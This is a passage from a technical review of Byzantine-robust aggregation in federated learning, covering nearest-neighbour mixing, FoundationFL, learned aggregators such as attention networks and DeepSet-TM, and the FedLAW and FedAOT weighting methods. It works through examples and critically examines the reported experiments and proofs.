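*Fixing by Mixing* offers a deterministic alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included, and then applies the usual rule. In the worked example with attackers at −10, each honest client's five nearest updates are the five honest ones, so all five honest values become 1.04, while the attackers' values become −3.42. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.04. Mixing helps less against the attackers who hide at 0.9. Krum returns 0.94 in that case, and its error falls from 0.14 to 0.10.

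Mixing gives any rule with a bounded $\kappa$ a new coefficient that shrinks in proportion to $f/n$, as the floor does. As Chen and colleagues restate the result, the new coefficient is at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. For Krum with 100 clients, mixing lowers the bound from 5.9 to 0.56 if there is one attacker, but raises it from 6.6 to 6.7 if there are ten. The proof therefore supports mixing when attackers are rare. For larger shares of attackers, the evidence is experimental. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Fixing by Mixing* reports clearly better accuracy than earlier methods when clients also use momentum, a running average of their past gradients that smooths out noise. The server still needs to know $f$, and mixing cannot recover information about a rare class if the few clients who hold it are not among any other client's neighbours.

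In FoundationFL, proposed by Fang and colleagues, the server adds synthetic updates to the real ones, then applies the ordinary median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set. It first records the largest and smallest value of each parameter across the clients' updates, which gives two extreme vectors. It then measures each client's distance to the nearer of the two, picks the client with the greatest such distance and adds copies of its update, usually half as many as there are clients. With more updates in the middle, honest outliers and attackers both have less influence on the result.

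FoundationFL greatly reduced error under attack in experiments by Fang and colleagues. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with moderate heterogeneity. On MNIST, an attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate from 6% to 27%, but with FoundationFL the error stayed at 5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the same attack produced 47% error without the synthetic updates and 19% with them. On phone sensor readings from 30 real users, whose data differ naturally, the error was 26% without them and 8% with them. The results depend heavily on how the server generates the synthetic updates. When Fang and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' values, the error on MNIST under the same attack rose to 91%.

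The convergence proof does not cover the tested method. It assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from its own clean data (proxy data), whereas the tested method copies a client's update, and that client may be an attacker. In the seven-client example, let one attacker send −10 and the other −4.4, halfway between −10 and the largest honest value of 1.2. The second attacker's value is then the farthest from both extremes, so the server adds three copies of it. The trimmed mean falls to −1.7, compared with 0.967 without the synthetic updates. The same attack defeated the forerunner of Krum, with one attacker moving the centre and another sending a value that matches it. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, 70 of the server's 150 values would be sent by attackers or copied from them. The median would still fall within the honest range, but a trimmed mean that removes 20 values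 from each end would include 50 of the hostile values, which the attackers could make as large as they liked.

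## Neural networks trained to aggregate on simulated attacks

The hand-designed rules treat an update as suspect if it lies far from the others, which works poorly when honest clients' updates also differ widely. A server that holds proxy data can instead train a neural network to distinguish honest clients from attackers. It simulates federated training on the proxy data and has some of the simulated clients attack. Because the server chose the attackers, it can label each simulated client as honest or malicious, which it could not do in a real federation. The trained network then acts as the aggregation rule in the real federation.

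In 2020, Li et al. (not the group behind FedLAW, 2023) proposed a forerunner of this approach, a detector built on an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns what normal updates look like, so it reconstructs them well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector treats an update with a large reconstruction error as a possible attack.

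In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen (2021) trained their network on both attacks and honest behaviour. They believed theirs was the first aggregation strategy that a server could adapt to different kinds of attack.

### From simulated updates to weights

Before real training begins, the server simulates federated training on its own data. Some simulated clients follow the normal procedure, and others carry out known attacks. The server labels each update as genuine or corrupted.

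An update may have millions of entries, far too many for a small network to learn from directly. The server therefore compresses the updates layer by layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and describes each vector by its position along those directions. With few clients, this compression can be lossless. Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so ten numbers per client and layer are enough to preserve every distance and angle between them. In Wan and Chen's published code (*server.py*), the server recomputes the projection for each round that it saves. A given number in a compressed update therefore has no fixed meaning from one round to the next, and the network has to rely on each update's position relative to the others.

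The network also needs a reference point, since the server doesn't know what the honest update should look like. It starts from the coordinate-wise median. Trained layers convert the median into an encoding $q$ and each client's compressed update into an encoding $k_i$. The client's score $s_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

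$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c\,s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{c\,s_j}}, \qquad c = 10.$$

Scores range from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the scale $c$ controls how sharply they respond to differences in score. With $c = 10$, a client that scores 0.1 less than another gets 37% of the other's weight; with $c = 1$, it gets 90%. Training adjusts the encoding layers until genuine updates receive most of the weight and corrupted ones receive little. FLTrust also scores clients by direction, but it compares the updates themselves with one the server computed. Here the network learns which features of an update to compare, and the reference comes from the clients.

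Softmax never produces a weight of zero, so even an attacker with the worst possible score would keep some influence, and could make up for a tiny weight by sending a longer vector. The server therefore drops every client whose weight is below $\varepsilon/n$, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With ten clients, the cut-off is 0.05, half of an equal share.

The network must ignore the order in which clients appear, because client 3 in one round may be a different phone from client 3 in the next. A simulation that always listed the attackers last could also teach an ordinary network to distrust the last few positions. Ten clients can appear in 3,628,800 orders, too many for a network to learn separately. Wan and Chen's attention network avoids this by applying the same encoding layers to every client and then adding up the weighted updates. Reordering the clients reorders their weights in the same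 way and leaves the sum unchanged. But such a network can't learn that a particular client has been reliable in the past.

### How sharp the cut-off is

Suppose eight honest clients have equal scores and two attackers each score $\delta$ less. Each attacker's weight is then

$$\frac{e^{-10\delta}}{8 + 2e^{-10\delta}},$$

which falls below 0.05 once $e^{-10\delta} < 4/9$, or $\delta > 0.081$. This is only 4% of the full range of scores. The network therefore doesn't have to separate the groups by much, but a small error in the wrong direction can be just as decisive. If the attackers outscore the honest clients by enough, the server drops every honest client instead.

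The table gives both thresholds for ten clients, assuming equal scores within each group.

| Attackers | Server drops the attackers if they score lower by | Server drops all honest clients if the attackers score higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.125 |

As the number of attackers rises, the network has to separate attackers from honest clients more clearly to exclude the attackers, and a smaller mistake is enough to make it exclude the honest clients.

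The first row also applies to a single honest client with unusual data. If that client scores 0.075 below nine others with equal scores, the server ignores it. A learned rule can therefore penalise rare data, as Krum does. Whether it does depends on the encodings, which in turn depend on whether the simulation included honest clients with similarly unusual data.

### Results on known and new attacks

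Wan and Chen tested federations of ten clients, one to four of them attackers, on four datasets. In the backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on the following shares of triggered images:

| Attackers among ten clients | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with attack-adaptive aggregation | 6.78% | 5.64% | 6.29% | 13.03% |

Under FedAvg, attack success ranged from 57.37% to 91.02%. The first three results in the table are below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, so they are no evidence of a working backdoor. The 13.03% with four attackers is only slightly above that level. Even a clean model should produce some successes, because the test in *server.py* puts the trigger on the test images and divides the successes by the size of the whole test set, which would normally include images that already belong to the attacker's class.

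FedAvg has no defence, so this comparison supports using a defence but not specifically a learned one. The most relevant tests of a learned rule use attacks that differ from the simulated ones. Wan and Chen also tested backdoor patterns that the network had not seen in training. The network withstood one or two attackers using new patterns, but not three or four.

The starting point may explain part of this. With ten clients, the median averages the fifth and sixth values. If one attacker sends an extremely low value, these are the fourth and fifth lowest of the nine honest values, close to the middle. If four attackers do so, they are the lowest and second lowest of the six honest values. The median is then biased towards the attackers, and the network has to recognise the attack to correct the bias. It can do this for a trigger it trained on, but it may recognise little in a new one. The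 thresholds in the earlier table also leave less room for error with four attackers than with one.

These results suggest that the network learned something specific to the simulated attacks it was trained on. This hardly matters when there are few attackers, because the median already gives a good reference. It matters most when there are many attackers, which is also when a server would gain most from a better rule than the median.

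### Simulation data and test data

The accuracy figures have another weakness: the aggregator may have learned from updates computed on the same images later used to evaluate it. Wan and Chen say that both the simulation and the final evaluation use the test set, and they don't describe splitting it between the two. The code in *server.py* measures accuracy and backdoor success on a single set of data held by the server, but it doesn't show which examples the simulated clients trained on.

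The possible benefit is indirect, since the aggregator only sets the weights of the clients' updates. It takes no images as input and doesn't change the model's parameters directly. But it could learn to favour updates that suit the test images, which would inflate the reported accuracy by an unknown amount. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between attack success of 13% or less and FedAvg's 57% or more, but it would matter in a comparison with another robust rule if the two differed by only a few points.

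The overlap also gives the server better proxy data than a real server could expect, because the data comes from exactly the distribution used to evaluate the finished model. The more recent *FedReason* (2026), which uses a large language model to choose the aggregation rule during training, is stricter and withholds the test set from every aggregator it compares.

The 2021 method is best seen as an early demonstration. The GitHub account cpwan, which hosts the code, lists the paper as accepted by FTL-IJCAI'21, a workshop. Several later methods set the clients' weights during federated training instead of training a network beforehand. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) adjusts the weights using feedback from validation data, and Parsa and colleagues fit them to the gradients and losses that clients report. Training an aggregator in advance has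 since produced more thorough results on a related problem, in which clients contribute predictions instead of updates.

### Combining predictions instead of updates

In federated inference, each client keeps a model it has already trained. To classify a new example, the server requests a prediction from every client, given as a vector of probabilities, one for each class, and combines the replies into one answer. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) studies how the server can do this when up to $f < n/2$ of the $n$ replies are false.

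Combining clients' replies to a query is easier than combining their updates in two ways. An attacker's reply must be a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, so the server never receives the enormous vectors that defeat a plain average. A false reply also affects only one answer, whereas a bad update changes the model for later rounds. But the attackers may be different clients for every query, so the server can't build up a record of which clients to trust.

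Even a good estimate of the honest clients' average reply can give the wrong answer, so replacing the average with the trimmed mean or the median may not be enough. Suppose three honest clients return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03). Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the first class wins. An estimate of (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is only 0.014 away from this average but makes the second class win.

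Dhasade and colleagues prove when the trimmed mean is safe. Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the clients' true probabilities for example $x$, taken for the class on which they disagree most. The trimmed mean gives the same answer as the average of all the true replies, whatever the attackers send, if the leading class in that average is ahead of the second by more than

$$\frac{2\,\sigma_x\,\bigl(\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt f\bigr)}{\sqrt{n-f}},$$

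where $\kappa$ is the upper bound on the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient given earlier. With 17 clients and one attacker, the required lead is about $1.8\,\sigma_x$. With four attackers it is about $5.6\,\sigma_x$, and since a lead can't exceed 1, the guarantee then applies only if $\sigma_x$ is below 0.18. Clients trained on different mixes of classes may easily disagree more than that. If half of them give a class probability 1 and the other half give it 0, the standard deviation is 0.5.

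The learned alternative is a type of network called a DeepSet. One small network, $\rho$, converts each client's reply $z_i$ into a list of features. The server averages these features over the clients, and a second small network, $\mu$, converts the result into the final probabilities:

$$\phi(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \mu\!\left(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(z_i)\right).$$

Like the attention network, the DeepSet ignores the order of the clients, because it applies the same $\rho$ to every reply and sums the results. Unlike a weighted average, it can respond to patterns in the replies. For instance, it could learn that a low-confidence vote for a rare class is often better evidence than several high-confidence votes for a common one.

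### Training against an attacker that adapts

Wan and Chen's network learned from a fixed collection of attacks. Dhasade and colleagues instead construct new attacks throughout training, a method known as adversarial training, which researchers first developed to protect image classifiers. The aim is to find network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst false replies:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{z \in \Gamma_f(x)} \; \ell\bigl(\phi_\theta(z),\,y\bigr).$$

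Here $D$ is the server's labelled data, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\Gamma_f(x)$ contains every set of replies in which at most $f$ clients' replies differ from their true ones. This objective is harder to achieve than good performance against a list of known attacks.

The server can't compute the maximum exactly, so it approximates the maximum by search. For each batch of examples, it picks a random group of up to $f$ clients to act as attackers and gives them random replies. It then changes those replies in 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the network's loss, and converts them back into valid probabilities after every step. Finally, it adjusts $\theta$ so that the network classifies the examples correctly despite the false replies, and repeats the process with a new group.

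Ignoring the clients' order greatly reduces the computation this search needs. With 17 clients and up to four attackers, there are 3,213 possible groups of attackers, compared with 61,489 ordered arrangements if the network were sensitive to order. Dhasade and colleagues sample 300 of the 3,213 groups, and for 25 clients and up to five attackers, they sample 5,000 of 68,405. The restriction to probabilities also reduces the computation, because the attacker has to search over only a few numbers per client, such as ten for CIFAR-10.

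When the trained network is in use, the server makes one more change. It replaces the average of the features with their coordinate-wise trimmed mean:

$$\mu\bigl(\text{trmean}_f(\rho(z_1),\dots,\rho(z_n))\bigr).$$

An attacker can send only probabilities, but $\rho$ may turn an unusual reply into extreme features, which trimming removes. With 17 clients and $f = 4$, the server keeps the middle nine values of each feature. It does not trim during training because that would take more computation. The combined method, DeepSet-TM, is partly learned and partly hand-designed, and its trimming step still requires an estimate of $f$.

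The server needs proxy data to train the network. In the experiments, it keeps 10% of the training set for this and divides the rest among the clients, so the network doesn't learn from the test images. The training procedure also assumes that the server has every client's true replies to the proxy data, since it simulates attacks by altering those replies. The threat model assumes that corruption happens at inference time, so it doesn't cover a client that lied from the start.

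### What trimming and adversarial training contribute

Dhasade and colleagues tested each component separately with 17 clients, four of them attackers. They used CIFAR-10, the similar but harder 100-class CIFAR-100, and AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They split the data with a Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.8, where 0.3 gives the most uneven split. The table shows percentage accuracy under the worst of five attacks.

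| DeepSet with | CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.8 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.3 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.8 | AG-News, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 32.1 | 46.0 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 47.4 | 76.4 |
| Trimmed mean only | 35.5 | 47.0 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial training only | 35.7 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 65.1 | 76.7 |
| Both | 43.0 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 |

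A network without the trimmed mean or adversarial training can be very fragile. On CIFAR-100 with the most uneven split, it scores 30.8%. Adding the trimmed mean raises this to 55.0% without retraining, and adversarial training then adds only 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10 with the same split, the trimmed mean adds 3.4 points and adversarial training adds another 7.5.

Several of the other differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Each score is an average over five runs. For AG-News, the standard deviations are between 0.9 and 2.2 points, while the four averages differ by only 1.1 points. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, the standard deviation reaches 6.7 points for adversarial training alone.

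One simple attack among the five is logit flipping, in which an attacker negates its true reply and scales it up. In the Strongest Inverted Attack, which Dhasade and colleagues designed, the attacker puts all its probability on the most likely wrong class, according to either its own estimate or the server's. This attack needs the smallest change to alter the outcome and was often the most damaging of the five. The other two attacks push the server towards the class it considers least likely, or towards the class least similar to the probable winner.

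This test excluded a sixth attack, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search step by step for the most damaging replies. The training procedure searches in much the same way, so including the attack would have unfairly favored the versions of the network that had trained against such a search.

### DeepSet-TM against the hand-designed rules

The comparison with hand-designed rules includes the PGD attack. Across the three datasets at α = 0.5, Dhasade and colleagues report that DeepSet-TM's worst-case accuracy is 4.7 to 22.2 points higher than the best alternative's. The alternatives are the plain mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the replies.

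Leaving out the PGD attack changes the results here too. The next table compares DeepSet-TM with the best of the four hand-designed rules, using each method's lowest average accuracy across attacks.

| Dataset | α | All six attacks: best hand-designed rule | All six attacks: DeepSet-TM | Without PGD: best hand-designed rule | Without PGD: DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 16.4 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
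| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 51.2 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 44.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| AG-News | 0.3 | 37.3 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 59.5 |
| AG-News | 0.5 | 55.3 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 77.5 |
| AG-News | 0.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

DeepSet-TM leads in every row, by 2.2 to 26.6 points, when all six attacks are included. When the PGD attack is excluded, it leads in six rows and trails in three, and its largest lead is six points. Much of its advantage therefore comes from withstanding PGD, the kind of attack it was trained against.

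Resistance to the PGD attack is still valuable, because PGD optimises the false replies against whichever rule the server uses. That makes it the closest of the six attacks to what a capable attacker would do. The hand-designed rules fail badly under it, while DeepSet-TM mostly withstands it, even when the search is longer than the one it trained on. On AG-News, tripling the number of steps from 50 to 150 didn't reduce DeepSet-TM's accuracy.

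In the columns without PGD, the median is usually the best hand-designed rule, but it loses a lot of accuracy under milder attacks. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.3, the median scores 55.1% under logit flipping, against 75.7% for DeepSet-TM and 75.6% for the plain mean. DeepSet-TM is nearly as robust as the median, and sometimes more robust, without losing as much accuracy. With no attack, it is slightly less accurate than the other learned methods in the comparison. Dhasade and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training.

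They also compared DeepSet-TM with COPUR, a 2022 method that, like the 2020 detector, relies on an autoencoder. COPUR uses the autoencoder to reconstruct what the clients' replies would have been without corruption, then passes the cleaned replies to a second network. COPUR works on raw scores instead of probabilities, so attackers can send large numbers. On CIFAR-10, raising the amplification in logit flipping from 1 to 16, or the number of attackers from one to four, reduced COPUR's accuracy almost to random guessing, while DeepSet-TM's accuracy stayed stable. COPUR did relatively well on CIFAR-100 under the Strongest Inverted Attack, possibly because it exploits how most of the 100 class scores are close to zero. A simpler autoencoder method, which only replaces the replies with their reconstruction, did worse than COPUR.

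Adversarial training would be harder to apply to client updates than to the probabilities clients send in federated inference. An attacker could change millions of parameters instead of ten or a hundred probabilities, and the parameters would have no natural limit on their size. Compression like Wan and Chen's would shrink the search, but every change to a false update would also change the principal components, and therefore the compressed honest updates. The server would also have to search for attacks whose harm is small in one round but accumulates over many, whereas in federated inference it can treat each query separately.

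## Aggregation weights fitted during training

FedLAW (2023), FedAOT and FedLAW (2026) give each client a weight and adjust the weights in every round, rather than training a network beforehand. FedLAW (2023) and FedAOT base these adjustments on the model's error on proxy data, while FedLAW (2026) uses the gradients and losses that clients report.

In the formulas below, $w_i$ is the model that client $i$ returns, and $\lambda_i$ is the client's weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

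### FedLAW (2023): fitting for accuracy

FedLAW (2023) multiplies the weighted average of the clients' models by one further number, $\gamma$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i w_i, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

FedAvg is the special case in which $\gamma = 1$ and each $\lambda_i$ is client $i$'s share of the data. Li and colleagues instead choose $\gamma$ and the $\lambda_i$ by gradient descent on the loss over the server's proxy data. They aim for accuracy on heterogeneous data, not defence against attackers.

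Their most unexpected finding was that $\gamma$ should often be below one. Since $w_i = w + \Delta_i$, the formula is the same as

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \Delta_i - (1-\gamma)\,w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the server applies 95% of the average update and shrinks every parameter of the old model by 5%. This resembles weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's parameters small so that it generalises better. On CIFAR-10 with moderately heterogeneous data, lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.93 raised a small network's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.3%. The best fixed $\gamma$ added about two percentage points for a larger network, ResNet8, and about one for AlexNet.

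A small fixed $\gamma$ does harm late in training, because the updates get smaller while the shrinkage does not. When Li and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ in every round, it rose towards one as the updates got smaller, and the update term stayed about 19 times as large as the shrinkage term.

None of this separates attackers from honest clients, since $\gamma$ multiplies every client's model alike. Only the $\lambda_i$ can do that. If the server moves a small amount of weight $\epsilon$ from client $j$ to client $i$, the proxy loss $L$ changes by approximately

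$$\epsilon\,\gamma\,\nabla L(w_{\text{new}}) \cdot (\Delta_i - \Delta_j).$$

Gradient descent moves weight towards clients whose updates reduce the server's own loss. Unlike in FLTrust, the length of an update matters as well as its direction, so a very large harmful update strongly pushes down its client's weight.

Li and colleagues report that in their experiments, FedLAW (2023) stays robust when some clients are corrupted, and when the proxy dataset is small or differs from the clients' data. However, FedLAW doesn't limit how much weight a client can receive or require the server to exclude any clients. It relies entirely on the proxy loss for protection, so biased or poisoned proxy data can give the wrong clients more weight.

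### FedAOT: one gradient step per round

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, from March 2026, uses proxy loss specifically for defence. Its method, FedAOT (Federated Adaptive Optimal Tuning), starts every client at $\lambda_i = 1/n$. In each round the server averages the clients' models with the current weights and measures the loss $L$ of the result on a small held-out dataset. It then adjusts the weights by one gradient step and rescales them:

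$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda_i}\right), \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Suppose the model has a single parameter and the server's loss is $(w-1)^2/2$, so the ideal value is 1. Four honest clients return 1 and an attacker returns −3. With equal weights of 0.2, the average is 0.2 and the slope of the loss there is −0.8. The derivative with respect to each client's weight is this slope multiplied by the value the client sent, or −0.8 for an honest client and +2.4 for the attacker. A gradient step with $\eta = 0.05$ raises each honest weight to 0.24 and lowers the attacker's to 0.08. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the attacker has 7.7% of the total instead of 20%.

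If every client sends the same values in the next round, the average is 0.69. The slope is then −0.31, and the update reduces the attacker's weight by less than five percentage points, to 3.0%. The adjustment slows as the model improves because changing the weights can no longer reduce the loss by as much.

FedAOT therefore responds to damage rather than malice, so an attack that hardly raises the loss on the held-out data produces hardly any signal. The fitted weights are consistent with this. In a test with 20 clients on Fashion-MNIST, they were still nearly uniform after 30 epochs when 20% of the clients were attackers, a level at which plain averaging also works well. When 90% were attackers, the two honest clients held almost all the weight. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact would be much harder to counter, and the paper leaves targeted attacks to future work.

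FedAOT adjusts the weights after it has formed the round's global model, so the new weights apply only from the next round. A client that behaves well and then sends a destructive update still has its full weight in the round when it attacks. Because weights carry over between rounds, the server also has to recognise returning clients, so FedAOT suits a group of hospitals better than a changing population of phones.

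The paper recommends softmax as a more stable alternative to dividing by the sum, though its experiments did not use it. The text describes applying softmax to separate internal scores, but the pseudocode applies it to the weights themselves, which would undo most of the defence. For example, if an attacker had zero weight and the other 19 of 20 clients shared the total equally, softmax would raise the attacker's weight to 4.8%, almost the 5% it started with.

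### FedAOT's results

The experiments used between 20 and 100 clients and made 20% to 90% of them malicious. The attackers changed every label to the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. FedAOT's accuracy hardly fell as attackers became more numerous:

| Malicious clients | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
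|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.78 | 97.71 | 97.85 | 98.19 | 97.77 |
| KMNIST | 94.84 | 92.46 | 90.60 | 88.22 | 91.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.53 | 89.27 | 88.83 | 88.90 | 88.46 |

The paper compares FedAOT with FedAvg, the geometric median and FoolsGold, which looks for colluding clients by measuring how similar their updates are. On MNIST with 40% attackers, FedAvg scored 92.9%, FoolsGold about 94% and the geometric median about 88%. All three collapsed once attackers had a majority, and their accuracy was below 2% with 70% attackers.

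Accuracies of 3% to 4% are well below the 10% expected from guessing, although the paper describes them as close to random. An accuracy below 2% suggests that the model learned the attackers' labels very well. All the attackers used the same false labelling, so the baselines learned it once attackers were in the majority.

This comparison gives little evidence about whether fitting the weights helps. None of the three baselines uses proxy data, so none could be safe against a Byzantine majority. FLTrust would have been a closer comparison, since it also has a clean dataset on the server. A model trained on the held-out data alone would also have been closer, since no attacker could affect it. The paper also leaves out the median and the trimmed mean, and it excludes Krum on the grounds that one wrong selection could ruin the model.

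FedAOT works against a wide range of attacks, according to its abstract, but the reported results cover only label flipping. According to the paper, FedAOT also still needs testing on highly heterogeneous data.

### FedLAW (2026): weights without proxy data

Parsa and colleagues want to fit the weights without any data on the server. They treat the weights as part of the training problem and choose them together with the model:

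$$\min_{w,\,\lambda}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i f_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i = 1,\quad 0 \le \lambda_i \le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights non-zero},$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the model's loss on client $i$'s data. The limit $s$ forces the server to ignore at least $n-s$ clients. The cap $t$ prevents it from relying on a few. The limits are compatible only if $st \ge 1$, since $s$ clients with a weight of at most $t$ must have a total weight of one.

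Minimising over the weights alone would simply favour clients that report low losses. A sign-flipping attacker could train honestly, report an honest loss and then reverse its update. Parsa and colleagues therefore evaluate each choice of weights by the loss after the update that those weights would produce. With $g_i$ for client $i$'s gradient and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the server tries to minimise

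$$\Phi(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, f_i\!\left(w - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j g_j\right).$$

Good aggregation weights select a group of clients whose combined update reduces the losses of those same clients. If the group includes a client whose update points in the opposite direction, the combined update reduces the other clients' losses by less.

The server can't compute $\Phi$ alone because it has no data, so each training round involves two exchanges with the clients:

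1. The server sends out the model $w$, and the clients return their gradients $g_i$.
2. The server uses the current weights to compute a trial model, $\tilde w = w - \alpha \sum_j \lambda_j g_j$, and sends it out. Each client returns its loss $\tilde f_i$ and its gradient $\tilde g_i$ on the trial model.
3. The server calculates a score for each client, converts the scores into permitted weights, and uses these with the original gradients $g_i$ to compute the new global model.

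The score is the old weight plus a correction:

$$h_i = \lambda_i + \beta\left(\alpha\, g_i \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j \tilde g_j \;-\; \tilde f_i\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how fast the weights change. A client's score rises if its gradient points the same way as the weighted average of the gradients on the trial model, and falls if its loss on that model is high. The losses help to expose poisoned data, which usually fits a good model badly. The gradients help to expose reversed updates.

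Parsa and colleagues tested whether the gradient term helps by comparing the method with a version that uses only the losses. With ten clients on MNIST, four of them malicious, both versions eventually reduced the attackers' weights to almost zero. The full method did so sooner, especially when attackers reversed their gradients.

Unlike FedAOT, FedLAW (2026) corrects the weights before it changes the global model. This requires a second exchange of messages and a second round of work from every client. Parsa and colleagues argue that the method learns enough per round to make up for the extra traffic, and report that it reached higher accuracy than competing methods in the same number of exchanges.

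### From scores to permitted weights

The scores usually violate the limits on the weights, so the server replaces them with the nearest set of weights that meets those limits. Parsa and colleagues prove that a simple procedure finds this set exactly. The server keeps the $s$ largest scores and sets the other weights to zero. It then shifts the remaining scores by the same amount, raises any negative results to zero, and lowers any results above $t$ to $t$. It chooses the amount so that the final weights sum to one.

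Take five clients with scores $h = (0.30,\ 0.28,\ 0.25,\ 0.20,\ -0.10)$ and limits $s = 4$ and $t = 0.30$. The server drops the fifth client. The other scores add up to 1.03, which is 0.03 too much, so it subtracts 0.0075 from each. The weights are

$$\lambda = (0.2925,\ 0.2725,\ 0.2425,\ 0.1925,\ 0).$$

None of the weights exceeds the cap. With a stricter cap of 0.28, the first client would get 0.28 and the next three would share the remaining 0.72, with weights of about 0.277, 0.247 and 0.197. With a cap of $t = 0.25$, each of the four would get 0.25 whatever their scores, so the server would choose only which clients to include.

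The main experiments came close to this last case. They used 200 clients and set $s$ to the true number of honest ones and $t$ to $1/(s-10)$. With 80 attackers, $s$ is 120 and the cap is 1/110, only 9% above an equal share of 1/120. Parsa and colleagues argue that earlier robust rules go wrong by giving equal weights to the clients left after filtering, which can leave some classes under-represented. But with a cap this low, their own rule can give little extra weight to remaining clients that hold a scarce class, so most of its advantage in these experiments must come from choosing which clients to exclude.

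Low scores can also exclude honest clients. Suppose $\beta = 0.01$ and two honest clients have equally well-aligned gradients, but one has a loss of 0.2 and the other, whose data is harder, has a loss of 0.5. In a single round, the second client's score falls by 0.003 relative to the first, while an equal share among 200 clients is 0.005. The cap limits how many clients the server can exclude, because at least $1/t$ clients must keep some weight.

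An excluded client is hard to bring back because its old weight is part of its next score. With 120 clients retained, a client with zero weight starts about 0.0083 behind. To overtake a retained client, the bracketed part of its score must be better by 0.83 at $\beta = 0.01$, or by 8.3 at $\beta = 0.001$. When the number of attackers is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with $s = n$ and reducing it gradually, partly to avoid dropping clients too early.

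### What the resilience theorem guarantees

Parsa and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected combined gradient stays within a calculable distance $\eta$ of the honest mean. If $\eta$ is smaller than the length of the honest mean, the combined gradient also points in roughly the right direction. The theorem requires $2f + 2 \le n$, so honest clients must outnumber attackers by at least two. It also makes the following assumptions:

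- No attacker sends a gradient longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximate this by clipping long updates.
- Honest clients' gradients and losses differ from one another by limited amounts, and sampling noise is bounded.
- The loss functions are smooth and the learning rate is small enough.
- The server finds the weights that minimise $\Phi$ exactly.

The algorithm does not satisfy the last assumption, because it takes one approximate step towards those weights in each round. The proof also fixes $s = n-f$ and $t = 1/(n-f)$, so every retained client has the same weight. It therefore covers the choice of clients but not the unequal weights that distinguish the method from ordinary filtering.

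The guarantee is weak compared with those for hand-designed rules. Consider the most favourable case, in which clients send exact gradients and differ only in their direction, and let $H$ be their typical distance from the mean. Even then, the theorem's error bound is at least

$$\left(2\sqrt f + \frac{2f}{\sqrt{n-f}}\right)H.$$

The trimmed mean's bound in the same situation is $\sqrt\kappa\,H$.

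| Clients and attackers | FedLAW (2026), lowest possible bound | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 clients, 20 attackers | $11.9\,H$ | $0.92\,H$ |
| 200 clients, 80 attackers | $32.5\,H$ | $6.0\,H$ |

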